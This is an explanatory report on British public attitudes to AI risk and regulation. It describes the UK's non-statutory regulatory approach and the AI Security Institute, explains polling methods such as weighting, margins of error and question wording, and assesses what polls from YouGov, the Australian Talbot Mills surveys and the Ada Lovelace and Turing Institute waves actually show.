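# Public Attitudes to AI Risk in the UK: Support for Quick Government Action or for Regulatory Restraint

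## How Britain regulates AI and how polls measure opinion about it

For several years, polling companies, research institutes and campaign groups have asked people in Britain about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and whether government should act on them. Most people say it should. Governments led by both main parties have nevertheless held off from passing a general AI law, and campaigners for such a law regularly cite the polls when pressing them to act. How strongly the polls support the campaigners' case depends partly on what Britain already has in place of a general law, and partly on how pollsters conducted the polls.

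### Regulation without an AI law

No single British statute governs AI. Companies that build or use it must obey laws on data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, most of which Parliament wrote for other purposes, as Business Quarter explained in *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Existing regulators enforce those laws, each in its own field. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants answers to the financial regulator for how it treats customers and to the data protection regulator for how it handles their data, much as it would if an employee did the scoring.

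The arrangement goes back to a white paper (a formal statement of government plans) published in March 2023 under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) set out five principles for regulators to apply: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which roughly means that people can challenge an AI decision that harms them. The government wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It gave the example of a chatbot, which poses different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice.

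The five principles had no legal force. Michelle Donelan, then the secretary of state, warned against "rushing to legislate too early" because of the burden on businesses, and the department added that rigid requirements could slow the government's own response to new technology. Ministers expected to introduce a law requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles once regulators had tried them out and Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed that the system worked well enough without one. The department also reported industry's complaint that the lack of cross-sector AI rules was creating uncertainty and could itself stifle innovation.

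The approach is least suited to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because these have too many uses to belong to any one regulator. Labour promised a law for the most powerful models in 2024 and has not brought one in. Britain relies instead on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it in February 2025 and, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), moved it to the centre of government. AISI describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its staff examine many models before release, but they never meant the results as certificates. techUK (2024), a trade body for technology companies, told its members to read them as early warnings of potential harm.

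AISI cannot compel companies to hand over their models and relies on their goodwill for access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and it took 17 days to restore access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British system, including that the government has no statutory power to get access to a model or halt its deployment, and that developers have no duty to report incidents. When AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing guarantees that the company will act.

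Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, sees compulsion as the greater danger. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that Reynolds argued on 6 December 2026 that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it passed a law on frontier AI, and that testing before release should not become a legal duty. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. They disagree about whether American developers would give up British customers sooner than accept a compulsory test. The 17-day interruption doesn't settle this. Britain had no AI law at the time, so not legislating had not protected its access, but the interruption also showed how quickly access can stop.

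For now the government is putting international agreement ahead of a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It hopes to secure that agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has asked rather than required AI companies to be transparent, and has offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. But Business Quarter also reported that a government spokesperson had conceded in September that the existing framework might not always be sufficient.

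### Wanting rules, wanting them soon, wanting them at a cost

The policy just described is an example of regulatory restraint, which means holding back new rules so that AI can develop more freely, or until the risks are clearer. The opposite is swift intervention, where the government acts now to control AI risks, before the harms are fully known and even if this slows development.

People who favour restraint in this sense may still want rules. Donelan expected some legislation eventually, and a member of the public can favour regulation and agree with her on the timing. This means separating three preferences: wanting rules at all, wanting them soon, and wanting them despite a stated drawback, such as later access to new products or lost ground against China. The second and third each include the first, but a person can want rules without holding either of the others.

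Imagine a respondent called Denise, who runs a small payroll firm in Wigan. When a pollster asks whether the government should regulate AI, she says yes at once, because a scammer recently rang her using a copy of her daughter's voice. Asked whether Parliament should pass a law this year or wait until the risks are clearer, she would choose to wait, because she doubts that ministers understand the technology yet. She would no longer want the rules if they meant getting new software a year after her American competitors. Her answers are compatible, and her doubt about ministers is common. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a May 2023 survey in which 68% of UK adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

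A pollster who asked only the first question would count Denise in the majority for regulation, and a campaigner could cite that majority to support swift intervention, which she opposes. A minister who knew only that she rejects the delay in software might wrongly take her for an opponent of regulation.

Few pollsters ask directly about timing. The closest common question is whether the government is doing too much, too little or about the right amount. In a September 2023 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 60% of UK respondents said "too little" about AI regulation. This shows clear dissatisfaction, but some of them presumably meant that the government was too slow, others that its plans were too weak, and others perhaps that they had never heard of it doing anything.

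### How pollsters find and count people

Britain has more than 50 million adults, and a pollster can usually afford to question only one or two thousand, so a poll's accuracy depends heavily on how those people got into the sample. Many polls cover only Great Britain, which leaves out Northern Ireland.

A polling company recruits the members of a probability panel by random selection, usually from a list of addresses. The research firm Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) describes a typical panel, Public Voice. Nobody can volunteer for it; members have to live at one of a controlled sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's master database. For a poll about AI in December 2025, Verian invited 5,803 members to answer online over a long weekend, and 1,427 did, a response rate of 24%.

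An opt-in panel consists of volunteers. The polling company draws samples from the panel and adjusts them to resemble the population. This is cheaper and quicker than random sampling, and many of the polls in newspapers use such panels. But nobody knows exactly how the volunteers differ from everyone else. They may well be more at ease with technology, which could skew the results of polls about AI.

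Probability panels have a milder version of the same problem. Three quarters of the people Verian invited did not take part, and others will have declined to join the panel at all. But Verian started from a random list and holds detailed profiles of its members, so it can model who did not respond and correct for some of the resulting bias. A careful opt-in poll may still be more accurate than a careless random one, but random selection gives a better reason to expect accuracy before anyone has seen the result.

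Researchers sometimes deliberately survey extra people from groups that an ordinary national sample reaches in numbers too small to analyse. *How do people feel about AI?*, by Modhvadia, describes a survey from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that did this for ethnic minorities, people on low incomes and people with few digital skills.

Either way, the sample needs weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches known population figures. In the simplest case, a person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. People who did not vote in the 2024 general election made up 27% of Verian's respondents but 46% of the population, so each non-voter counted on average as 46/27, or about 1.7 people. Weighting cut Labour voters from 29% of the sample to 19%, so each counted on average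 as about two thirds of a person.

Adjustments of this size can move a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of voters and 50% of non-voters favour some measure. Verian's raw sample would put support at about 65%, and the weighted sample at 61%. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that the pollster measures. If the non-voters who answer surveys take more interest in public affairs than those who don't, giving them extra weight still leaves non-voters misrepresented.

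Even a flawless random sample will differ from the population by luck. The margin of error expresses how far. For a percentage *p*, written as a fraction, in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

For a result of 50% in a sample of 2,000, *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.25. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.000125, the square root of that is about 0.0112, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.022, a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The figure 1.96 comes from the bell curve and sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if pollsters drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within 2.2 points of the true value. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many people.

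Results for small groups within a poll are much less certain than the headline figure. Verian's sample had 103 people aged 18 to 24, which gives a margin of error of nearly ten points for that group. Comparisons between polls are also less certain than a single headline figure. If two separate polls of 2,000 people each show about half in favour, chance could easily explain a difference of up to roughly three points.

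Weighting widens the margin of error because a sample in which some answers count more than others holds less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures this loss. A rough calculation from Verian's vote figures alone gives its sample of 1,427 people an effective size of about 1,200, which raises the margin from 2.6 points to 2.8. The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, so it has no strict justification for opt-in panels. Pollsters often quote a margin for these panels anyway, and it is best treated as a minimum.

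Poll results also depend on how people who give no answer are counted. When Verian asked how confident people were that AI is "being used responsibly", 47% of all adults were not very or not at all confident. Another 4% said they didn't know, and 10% weren't asked because they had not heard of any AI tools. Excluding both groups raises the figure from 47% to 55%. Both figures are correct, but only the second would support a headline saying that "most people" lack confidence.

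### Question forms and their biases

The margin of error also excludes the effect of question wording, which is often a larger problem. Dreksler and colleagues warn that small differences in terminology can produce vastly different answers. So can differences in time horizon, such as asking about automation within five years or within a lifetime. They found few surveys that had asked the public the same questions for long enough to show a trend.

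Much polling on AI asks people whether they agree or disagree with a statement. This format is quick but prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people agree out of politeness, others because agreeing takes less thought. Suppose that half the public wants tighter regulation of AI, 35% want the government to leave it alone, and 15% will agree with anything. "The government should regulate AI more tightly" would then get 65% agreement, and "The government should leave AI alone" would get 50%. To spot the problem, a pollster needs to use both statements, for example by giving each to a random half of the sample, and check whether the two figures add up to more than 100%.

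The direction of the statement therefore affects how much weight a result deserves. In an October 2022 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 71% of respondents worldwide disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed". People who tend to agree with any statement would have counted against regulation there, so acquiescence cannot explain the majority and probably shrank it. Readers would have more reason to discount a poll in which 71% agreed that regulation *is* needed, because acquiescence could have inflated that figure. With either wording, respondents judge a single proposition, usually without being told of any drawbacks or of other uses for the government's time.

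A second form of question asks people to pick from a list, such as the risks that worry them most or the policies they would support. Respondents can't pick an option that isn't listed, and they may pick one they would never have thought of themselves. People reading a screen tend to favour the first options and people listening to an interviewer the last, so good pollsters shuffle the order. Where respondents may tick as many items as they like, an item can score highly because a great many people approve of it only mildly.

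Trade-off questions make people choose between two goods, such as regulation and faster development. They come closest to measuring the third preference, wanting rules despite a stated drawback, and acquiescence affects them less because there is no single statement to agree with. But they are harder to word fairly. "Even if it means slower progress" is easy to accept because few people can picture what they would lose, while "even if NHS patients wait longer for new treatments" might greatly reduce support for the same policy. Some respondents will also reject the choice because they believe good rules help the industry, as the 2023 white paper partly suggested. If they can't say so, they must pick an answer they don't agree with. Offering "neither" or "don't know" helps them, but it also lets everyone else avoid the trade-off.

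None of these forms on its own measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Someone may tell pollsters that AI needs regulating and then vote on taxes. Ministers risk little by disappointing a very large majority if hardly anyone in it would change their vote over the issue, and they may worry more about a small group that would. To measure salience, pollsters ask people to name the most important issues facing the country. An open question is a harder test than a list that includes AI, because the list reminds people of a subject that many would not have raised themselves.

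## YouGov's choice between regulation and free development

The most direct British measure of the choice between controlling AI and leaving it alone is a trade-off question from the polling company YouGov, reported by English, Posthofen and colleagues in a research paper for the company. YouGov asked people which of two aims mattered more to them. One was for governments to bring in "effective regulations", "even if this slows down the development of AI". The other was for AI and other new technology to be "developed freely", even at the price of a less regulated industry. In Great Britain, 78% chose regulation, 8% chose free development and 14% chose neither.

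YouGov asked this question in either the September or the December 2025 round of a monthly European survey. The British sample had more than 2,000 adults from YouGov's opt-in panel and was balanced to represent the country demographically and politically.

The 70-point lead for regulation is too large for undecided respondents or sampling error to explain. If all of the 14% who chose neither statement had picked free development when pressed, regulation would still have led by 78% to 22%. A tie would require another 28 points to switch, more than a third of the people who chose regulation. The margin of error on 78% in a sample of 2,000 is about 1.8 points. Acquiescence can't explain the lead either, because respondents chose between two statements rather than agreeing or disagreeing with one. If the result misleads, the cause must be either the wording of the two statements or the kind of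 people who join YouGov's panel.

YouGov got very similar numbers a few months later in *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a one-question poll of 4,668 adults in Great Britain on 19 February. Respondents chose the view closest to their own, and the answers split 79%, 8% and 13%. The opening words of the question would suit many different pairs of answers, and similar percentages can't establish that YouGov offered the same ones. The February poll is best left out of the case until the answer labels are known.

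Its sample is large enough to make the figure of 79% precise, whatever that answer was:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 4,668) ≈ 0.012

That is a margin of 1.2 percentage points either way, or a little more after weighting. If the options turn out to have been the same, the two polls would show no change over the winter, because their results differ by one point and chance alone could produce a gap of about two points between samples of these sizes.

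### What people thought they were giving up

"Slows down the development of AI" is a vague description of the drawback of regulation, because it doesn't specify what would be delayed or who would go without it. Most respondents probably pictured nothing in particular, but one might have pictured a chatbot that improves every two years instead of every six months, and another a cancer drug that comes too late for a relative.

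Some people don't see slower AI development as a drawback. When YouGov asked in August 2025 whether the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, Britons were almost evenly split: 28% thought the benefits were greater and 31% the risks. In the later surveys, the share of Britons who thought AI was bad for society was 23 points larger than the share who thought it was good, and for economic growth the gap was 10 points. Most Britons also have a negative opinion of AI companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, though they dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more. Someone who expects AI to do harm may want both regulation and slower development, so choosing regulation involves no trade-off for them.

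The 78% who chose regulation therefore include both people who accepted a sacrifice and people who didn't see one. In the August survey, 31% thought the risks of AI were greater than the benefits. Even if all of them chose regulation, the remaining 47 percentage points would have to come from people who thought the benefits were greater, saw little difference or weren't sure. This comparison is approximate because the surveys were separate, but dislike of AI can't be the whole explanation. In Spain, where people are much more positive about AI, 73% still chose regulation.

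The caveat attached to free development is also odd. "Even if this means that the industry is less regulated" hardly names a drawback, because free development means less regulation. YouGov warned people who leaned towards regulation that they might lose something, but it did not warn the other side that anyone might get hurt. A matching caveat, such as "even if this means that AI causes more accidents", seems unlikely to have won more people over to free development, so in this respect the wording probably lowered the regulation figure.

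YouGov also tested a downside that is easier to imagine than slower software development, the loss of American goodwill. It asked whether the UK should enforce its regulations on big technology companies even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, or soften its approach to improve relations with him. Britons chose enforcement by 75% to 9%, so the majority hardly shrank. But as English and colleagues point out, Trump's unpopularity probably explains a good part of this result. Some respondents may have seen annoying him as a benefit.

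Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* provides a better check. Respondents had to choose between safety and economic opportunity across six policies, and the report concluded that the public "overwhelmingly favours more active regulation of AI". Its sample also came from YouGov, in December 2025, so any peculiarity of YouGov's volunteers would affect both results. "Economic opportunity" is closer to most people's lives than the pace of AI development, but it is still less concrete than a job or a hospital appointment.

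### The missing middle option

People who wanted something between regulation and free development had nowhere to go in YouGov's question except "don't know". An Australian survey shows what can happen when they are given somewhere. The source is Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), published in February by a campaign connected with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation. The research firm Talbot Mills questioned 2,010 adults online between 20 and 28 January and asked which approach Australia should take:

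- Strict rules to limit risk, "even if it slows innovation"
- A balanced approach, with "clear rules to protect people" that still left room for innovation
- Minimal rules, under which Australia would "let the market decide" and regulate only once problems appeared

The balanced approach was the most popular answer by a wide margin. Talbot Mills then asked only the people who had chosen it which way they leaned, "even if only slightly", and added their answers to those of everyone else. In the combined results, 69% favoured strict rules. The firm had used the same method in August 2025.

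| | Strict rules | Balanced approach | Minimal rules | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, three options | 28% | 61% | 4% | 7% |
| August 2025, middle option removed | 64% | – | 26% | 11% |
| January 2026, three options | 36% | 53% | 5% | 5% |
| January 2026, middle option removed | 69% | – | 22% | 9% |

Almost half of the final 69% in January were therefore people who had first asked for balance and leaned towards strict rules only when pushed to choose. Support for minimal rules rose from 5% to 22%, so more than three quarters of it came from people who hadn't chosen it when balance was an option. A two-way question makes both groups look larger and more firmly decided than they are.

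Australia is a reasonable guide to Britain because Australians answered YouGov's trade-off question much as Britons did, by 76% to 10%. In January, 36 of the 69 percentage points for strict rules came from people who chose them from the start. If the British 78% divided in the same proportion, about 41% of Britons would choose strict rules even if they slow AI when offered a balanced option, and most of the rest would choose the balanced option. This is a guess based on another country and a different question, but it gives some idea of how much of the 78% might be firm support.

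The support for the balanced option does little to strengthen the case for restraint, because that option also included regulation, in the form of "clear rules to protect people". Together, 89% wanted clear or strict rules from the outset, while 5% would leave things to the market until something went wrong. Those who chose the balanced option differed from those who wanted strict rules over how much innovation to give up. They reasonably hoped to have both rules and innovation, but a trade-off question is meant to find out what people would choose if they couldn't have both.

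It is also unclear whether people who choose "balanced" have a definite position. Before the August survey, researchers ran focus groups in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report August 2025* (2025) records that most participants strongly favoured a balanced approach but had little idea what one might look like in practice. When the choice was between strong and minimal rules, participants almost always preferred strong ones, though men in Perth were more open to an unconstrained rollout. Because "balanced" sounds appealing, a middle option with that name will draw people who haven't thought much about the matter as well as people with a considered preference for moderation.

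The sponsor wants AI regulated, which is a reason for some caution about the poll's wording. But the sponsor also published the three-way result, which supports its case less strongly than the 69% figure does.

YouGov's volunteers may be unusually comfortable with technology, and the Australian figures also suggest how this could skew its poll. Once the middle option was removed, 32% of Australians who used AI favoured minimal rules, compared with 22% of all adults. If British AI users lean the same way and YouGov's panel has too many of them, its poll will have slightly understated support for regulation.

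### "Effective" regulation by "governments"

One of YouGov's options specified "effective" regulation. That wording assumes the government would regulate well, and doubt about this may be the most common reason for hesitating. Denise, who doubts ministers, could consistently choose that option and then oppose their next bill. *What does the public think about AI*, a research overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the same combination among the wider public: general support for regulation, but trust in governments that is often not high.

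"Developed freely" also sounds appealing, which may have offset some of the advantage that "effective" gave regulation. A clean test would be to drop "effective" for a random half of the sample and compare the two halves. Without such a test, Australia allows a crude comparison, because two pollsters asked Australians a similar forced choice within a few months of each other. YouGov set "effective regulations" against free development and found a 66-point lead for regulation. Talbot Mills set "strict rules" against minimal ones and, after the follow-up question, found a 47-point lead.

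The 19-point difference reflects everything that varied between the two surveys, including the panel, the date and the mention of limiting risk, so the word "effective" can account for only part of it. Subtracting all 19 points from the British lead of 70 would leave a lead of 51, which is much less impressive but still large.

People can also doubt the government without wanting less of it. Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), a later summary of the Australian work, quotes a woman in a Perth focus group who worries that the government might be too slow to keep up with AI, but adds that "they probably are the only people that can manage it". Others in the groups trusted companies even less. For people like these, low confidence in ministers is a reason to want better regulation, and "effective" accurately describes what they want.

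In the same sentence, YouGov also wrote "governments", in the plural, and didn't mention the British one. A respondent who shares the business secretary's view that no country can pass a frontier AI law alone could still choose regulation, in the hope that governments would act together. The question about Trump does name the UK and drew almost as large a majority, but it concerns enforcing rules on big technology companies in general. It doesn't measure how many people want Parliament to pass an AI law while other countries wait.

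### No date

YouGov's question didn't specify when the regulations should come, so someone who wants a law this parliamentary session and someone who would wait five years could both choose regulation. The result is good evidence that people want rules, and reasonable evidence that they would accept a vaguely described downside to get them. It is much weaker evidence about whether they want them soon.

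People who accept a slowdown in AI development are presumably not thinking of the distant future, since rules can only slow AI down while it is still developing. A campaigner might argue that this implies support for quick action. But ministers who want to wait also expect AI to keep developing for many years, and a law passed in 2030 could slow it down too.

The Australian survey addresses this more directly. Its minimal option was to "only regulate if issues arise", which is how many ministers would defend restraint, with government watching and stepping in when there is something to fix. In January only 5% chose this option at first, and 22% ended up choosing it. That is still a minority, but it is more than twice the 10% of Australians who chose free development when YouGov asked, so restraint may well be more popular when it comes with a promise to act later. The option also asked people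 to "let the market decide", which may have led some who would happily have waited to reject it.

A pollster could settle much of this by asking people who choose regulation whether the government should bring in the rules within the next year or wait until the risks are clearer. Without that follow-up question, the 78% can't be used as the share of people who want swift intervention.

### British worry through 2026

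Most of the evidence suggests that public worry about AI has risen, though it is harder to say how fast. If it has risen since YouGov asked its question, some people who would have waited then may no longer be willing to wait.

On 4 December 2025, YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, though only 29% were very concerned and the rest were "somewhat" so. In the summer of 2025, YouGov had asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. On average, 61% picked nuclear war, 14% the bees dying out, and 13% robots or AI. The average isn't a British figure, but it suggests that many people who say they are concerned about AI when a pollster raises the subject would put other dangers well ahead of it.

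Opinium's April 2026 polling for King's College London's *AI and the future of work* found the public more negative than positive about AI, with many people undecided. Seven in ten were worried about AI's economic impact, according to the college's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created.

The best evidence of change over time comes from *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026), for which Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults from 12 to 15 June. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) compares the main result with one from October 2023. The share who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% to 52%, and the share who saw more benefits than risks fell from 38% to 34%. If the 2023 sample was about as large, chance could explain a difference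 of roughly three points, so these four-point changes are probably real, though "pushback" is a strong word for them. They happened over more than two and a half years, while AI itself changed enormously.

Comparing results from different pollsters would greatly exaggerate the trend. YouGov found in August 2025 that 31% of Britons thought the risks were greater, and Deltapoll found 52% ten months later. But about four in ten of YouGov's respondents didn't choose a side, compared with 14% of Deltapoll's. Most of the apparent 21-point rise probably reflects how many people were led to choose a side in each survey, which is again the problem of the missing middle option.

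Devlin and colleagues also asked what people were doing about their worries. In response, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, and 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. The most common reason for limiting use was concern about privacy, security and compliance, at 29%. The second was a preference for working in the usual way, at 22%, which has little to do with risk. Young adults in Generation Z were more likely than millennials or baby boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit their use of it.

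Other surveys that summer found people worried about particular harms. In June, the ONS (2026), Britain's official statistics office, asked adults how AI might affect their own lives. The negative effects they named most often were being unable to tell whether news is fake (81%) and the use of personal data without consent (77%). About four in ten didn't think AI could have any positive impact on their lives. Yet when the ONS asked about the most important issues facing the country, the top answers were the cost of living, the NHS and the economy. The Work Foundation, a think tank at Lancaster University, reported in *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* that 54% of adults were worried about employment, up 13 points in a year, and that one in three thought AI could put their job at risk. A weak labour market will account for some of that rise.

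YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in September, after a week of public warnings about the technology. A poll taken straight after alarming news may record worry that later fades. Ipsos (2026) reported in the same month that British anxiety about technology had reached record levels, although its survey covered technology as a whole.

In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found unease, especially over privacy and trust, but also that half of Britons were using AI every week. In surveys from late 2025, a third had said they used it at least weekly for work or in their personal lives. The questions may have differed, but if the increase is even roughly right, worry and use have grown together. Savanta's *AI Polling* (2026), published on 4 December for the communications regulator Ofcom, covers both UK adults' use of AI and their attitudes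 to it.

If YouGov repeated its trade-off question, the results might not show growing worry. With 78% already choosing regulation and only 8% against, few people are left to change sides, and someone who moves from mild support to real impatience would give the same answer as before. The Australian question, which has three options, can better detect that kind of change. Between August 2025 and January 2026, the share of Australians choosing strict rules rose from 28% to 36%, mostly because fewer chose the balanced approach, while the share choosing minimal rules hardly moved.

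## The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institute surveys

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, have jointly surveyed the British public twice, two years apart. The surveys used random samples rather than volunteers and provide evidence of change over time in Britain.

For the first wave, 4,010 adults in Great Britain answered questions in November and December 2022. They were members of Public Voice, the panel that Verian also used for its December 2025 poll. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the survey opened, so Modhvadia treats the results as showing opinion before the surge of interest in chatbots. The second wave ran from 25 October to 24 November 2024 on a different random panel, owned by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen). NatCen invited 5,650 members,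 and 3,513 UK residents completed the survey, a response rate of 62%.

That looks much better than the 24% for Verian's long-weekend poll, but it counts only refusals at the last stage. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the panel's members came from earlier random surveys such as British Social Attitudes, so they had already agreed to one survey and then to joining a panel before anyone asked them about AI. In both waves about 6% of respondents answered by telephone, either because they preferred to talk or because they don't use the internet, and online polls usually miss people who don't use the internet.

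The second wave included extra people from ethnic minorities, on low incomes or with few digital skills, but some groups were hard to reach. The panel had only 353 Black members. NatCen invited all of them and 198 took part, so the margin of error for Black respondents is about seven percentage points.

### Eight uses of AI

The researchers asked mostly about particular uses of AI because few people have a settled idea of what "AI" covers. In a 2022 government survey that Modhvadia cites, only 13% of respondents said they could give a full explanation of it. When a pollster asks whether AI worries them, one person may think of a killer robot and another of the adverts on her phone, but the poll counts their answers together.

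The first wave covered 17 uses, from robotic vacuum cleaners to autonomous weapons, and each person answered questions about nine of them. In the second wave everyone answered about the same eight. The researchers described each use, then asked separately how beneficial and how concerning people found it. These were the results for six of the eight in 2024:

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Found it beneficial | Found it concerning |
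|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT | 61% | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |

Asking about benefit and concern separately lets people report both, where a single question would make them choose. For facial recognition, the shares who found it beneficial and concerning add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the public find it both. Modhvadia reports a similar mix for cancer detection, with 86% saying it was beneficial for AI to assess cancer risk from a scan and 64% worrying that professionals would rely on it too heavily.

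The table also shows that some of these subjects were new to many respondents. Well over half were concerned about AI in welfare assessments, but fewer than one in five had heard of it before. Most of that concern must be a reaction to a description they had just read. The reaction may still be sensible, but respondents are unlikely to have been raising the issue with their MPs.

Opinions that differ this much between uses fit quite well with the 2023 white paper's plan to regulate uses rather than the technology. Polls that offer a choice between regulating "AI" and leaving it alone capture them less well. Someone could want a ban on mental health chatbots, light rules for ordinary chatbots and no delay to the use of AI in cancer scans, but would have had to give one answer for all three to YouGov's trade-off question.

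### From 62% to 72%

In both surveys, the researchers asked about particular uses of AI and then about AI as a whole. They gave people a list and asked which items, if any, "would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used". People could tick as many as they liked. One option was laws and regulations that would ban some uses and guide how AI is used in general. In 2022, 62% ticked it, and in 2024, 72% did.

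Luck in drawing the samples cannot explain a rise of ten points. For a difference between two separate samples, the uncertainties of both go under the square root:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 4,010 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 3,513) ≈ 0.021

The margin is therefore 2.1 points, and the ten-point rise is nearly five times as large. Weighting makes the true margin wider, but even if it had halved each sample's effective size, the margin would be only three points. Chance would regularly produce a ten-point gap only if each sample's effective size were below 180 people.

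Differences between the two surveys are a more serious possible explanation. Modhvadia warns that comparisons between the waves are "indicative of trends" and don't prove a change, partly because the samples were composed differently. Only some of these differences can be ruled out.

The second wave added Northern Ireland, where 4% of the respondents lived. Even if all of them had chosen the law option, the figure for the rest of the UK would still have been about 71%. Adding Northern Ireland can therefore explain little more than one percentage point of the rise.

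The extra respondents on low incomes and with few digital skills would instead have lowered the figure. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2024 data in *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the 2025 British Social Attitudes report, and found these groups less likely to tick the law option. If weighting did not fully correct for their numbers, 72% is too low.

The wording of the option about laws stayed the same apart from a comma. The list grew from seven items to eight because the researchers split a general item about explanations into two. People could tick every item, so the extra one had no obvious way to raise the score for laws. If they could have chosen only one, it would have taken support from the others.

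The change of panel is harder to dismiss. NatCen's panel members may tick more boxes than members of Public Voice, the panel Kantar ran in 2022, perhaps because they have had more practice with long surveys about public affairs. The share who said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable also rose, from 59% to 65%, which is slight evidence for this explanation. If those six points reflect a general increase in ticking, the rise specific to laws is four points. This probably subtracts too much, since people who had become more worried about AI would also tick more boxes.

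People's answers may also have depended on which uses of AI they had just considered. Everyone in the first wave had considered unlocking a phone with facial recognition, and many had considered robotic vacuum cleaners, neither of which seems to need a new law. The second wave dropped both and added mental health chatbots. But it also dropped autonomous weapons and targeted political advertising, two of the uses that people had disliked most in 2022, so it isn't clear which list would have made laws more appealing.

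The rise is probably real, though it could be closer to four points than ten. Concern about AI in welfare assessments rose 15 points over the same period, from 44% to 59%, and a change of panel is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

The apparent change in who people think should be responsible for AI safety calls for even more caution. In 2022, 41% said an independent regulator should be most responsible for making sure AI is used safely. In 2024, 58% did, and the same share named the companies developing AI. Both figures had risen by at least 15 points. The 2022 survey allowed people at most two answers, so we would expect such rises if the 2024 survey allowed more.

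### The power to stop a product

The second wave also asked how important it was for the government or independent regulators, and not only private companies, to have four powers: stopping the use of a harmful product, monitoring risks, setting safety standards, and getting safety information from developers. Modhvadia explains that the researchers chose these powers because they might feature in a future AI bill. Of the respondents, 88% thought it important to be able to stop a product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public.

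This is better evidence of public support for binding regulation than the comfort question, because stopping a product against a company's wishes requires legal authority. It also concerns one of the gaps that MPs on the business committee found in the British system.

But almost anyone would think it important to stop a product that seriously endangers the public. The danger is part of the question, and respondents didn't have to weigh it against anything. We also can't tell much from the answer about when respondents want the government to act. A minister who wants to leave AI alone until problems appear could also want the power to withdraw a product in an emergency. But Parliament would need to legislate before the emergency for that power to be ready.

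### Comfort is not the same as demand

The 72% figure is the share of people who said laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI. They were not asked whether they wanted or supported such laws, but the figure has been reported that way. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) gives the correct finding in its headline, then presents it as part of a "strong public demand for laws, regulation and action on AI policy". NatCen reports that 72% "support laws regulating AI use".

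The 72% who ticked the law option indicated that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, but not that they think the government should pass them, would accept their drawbacks, or want them soon. Similarly, a nervous air passenger might be more comfortable with a third pilot in the cockpit without thinking airlines should have to provide one. The question mentioned no drawback, and people could tick every option, so the 72% includes those who only mildly liked the idea. Denise, the payroll owner who wants rules but not yet, would have ticked it too.

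The option doesn't mention *new* laws either. Some respondents may have assumed that Britain already had laws of this kind and found that comforting.

The other 28%, however, may include people who support regulation. Someone who thinks AI should never make important decisions might leave the box empty because no law would make them comfortable with it. Someone else might already be comfortable and still think a law sensible. The comfort question can therefore understate support for regulation as well as overstate it.

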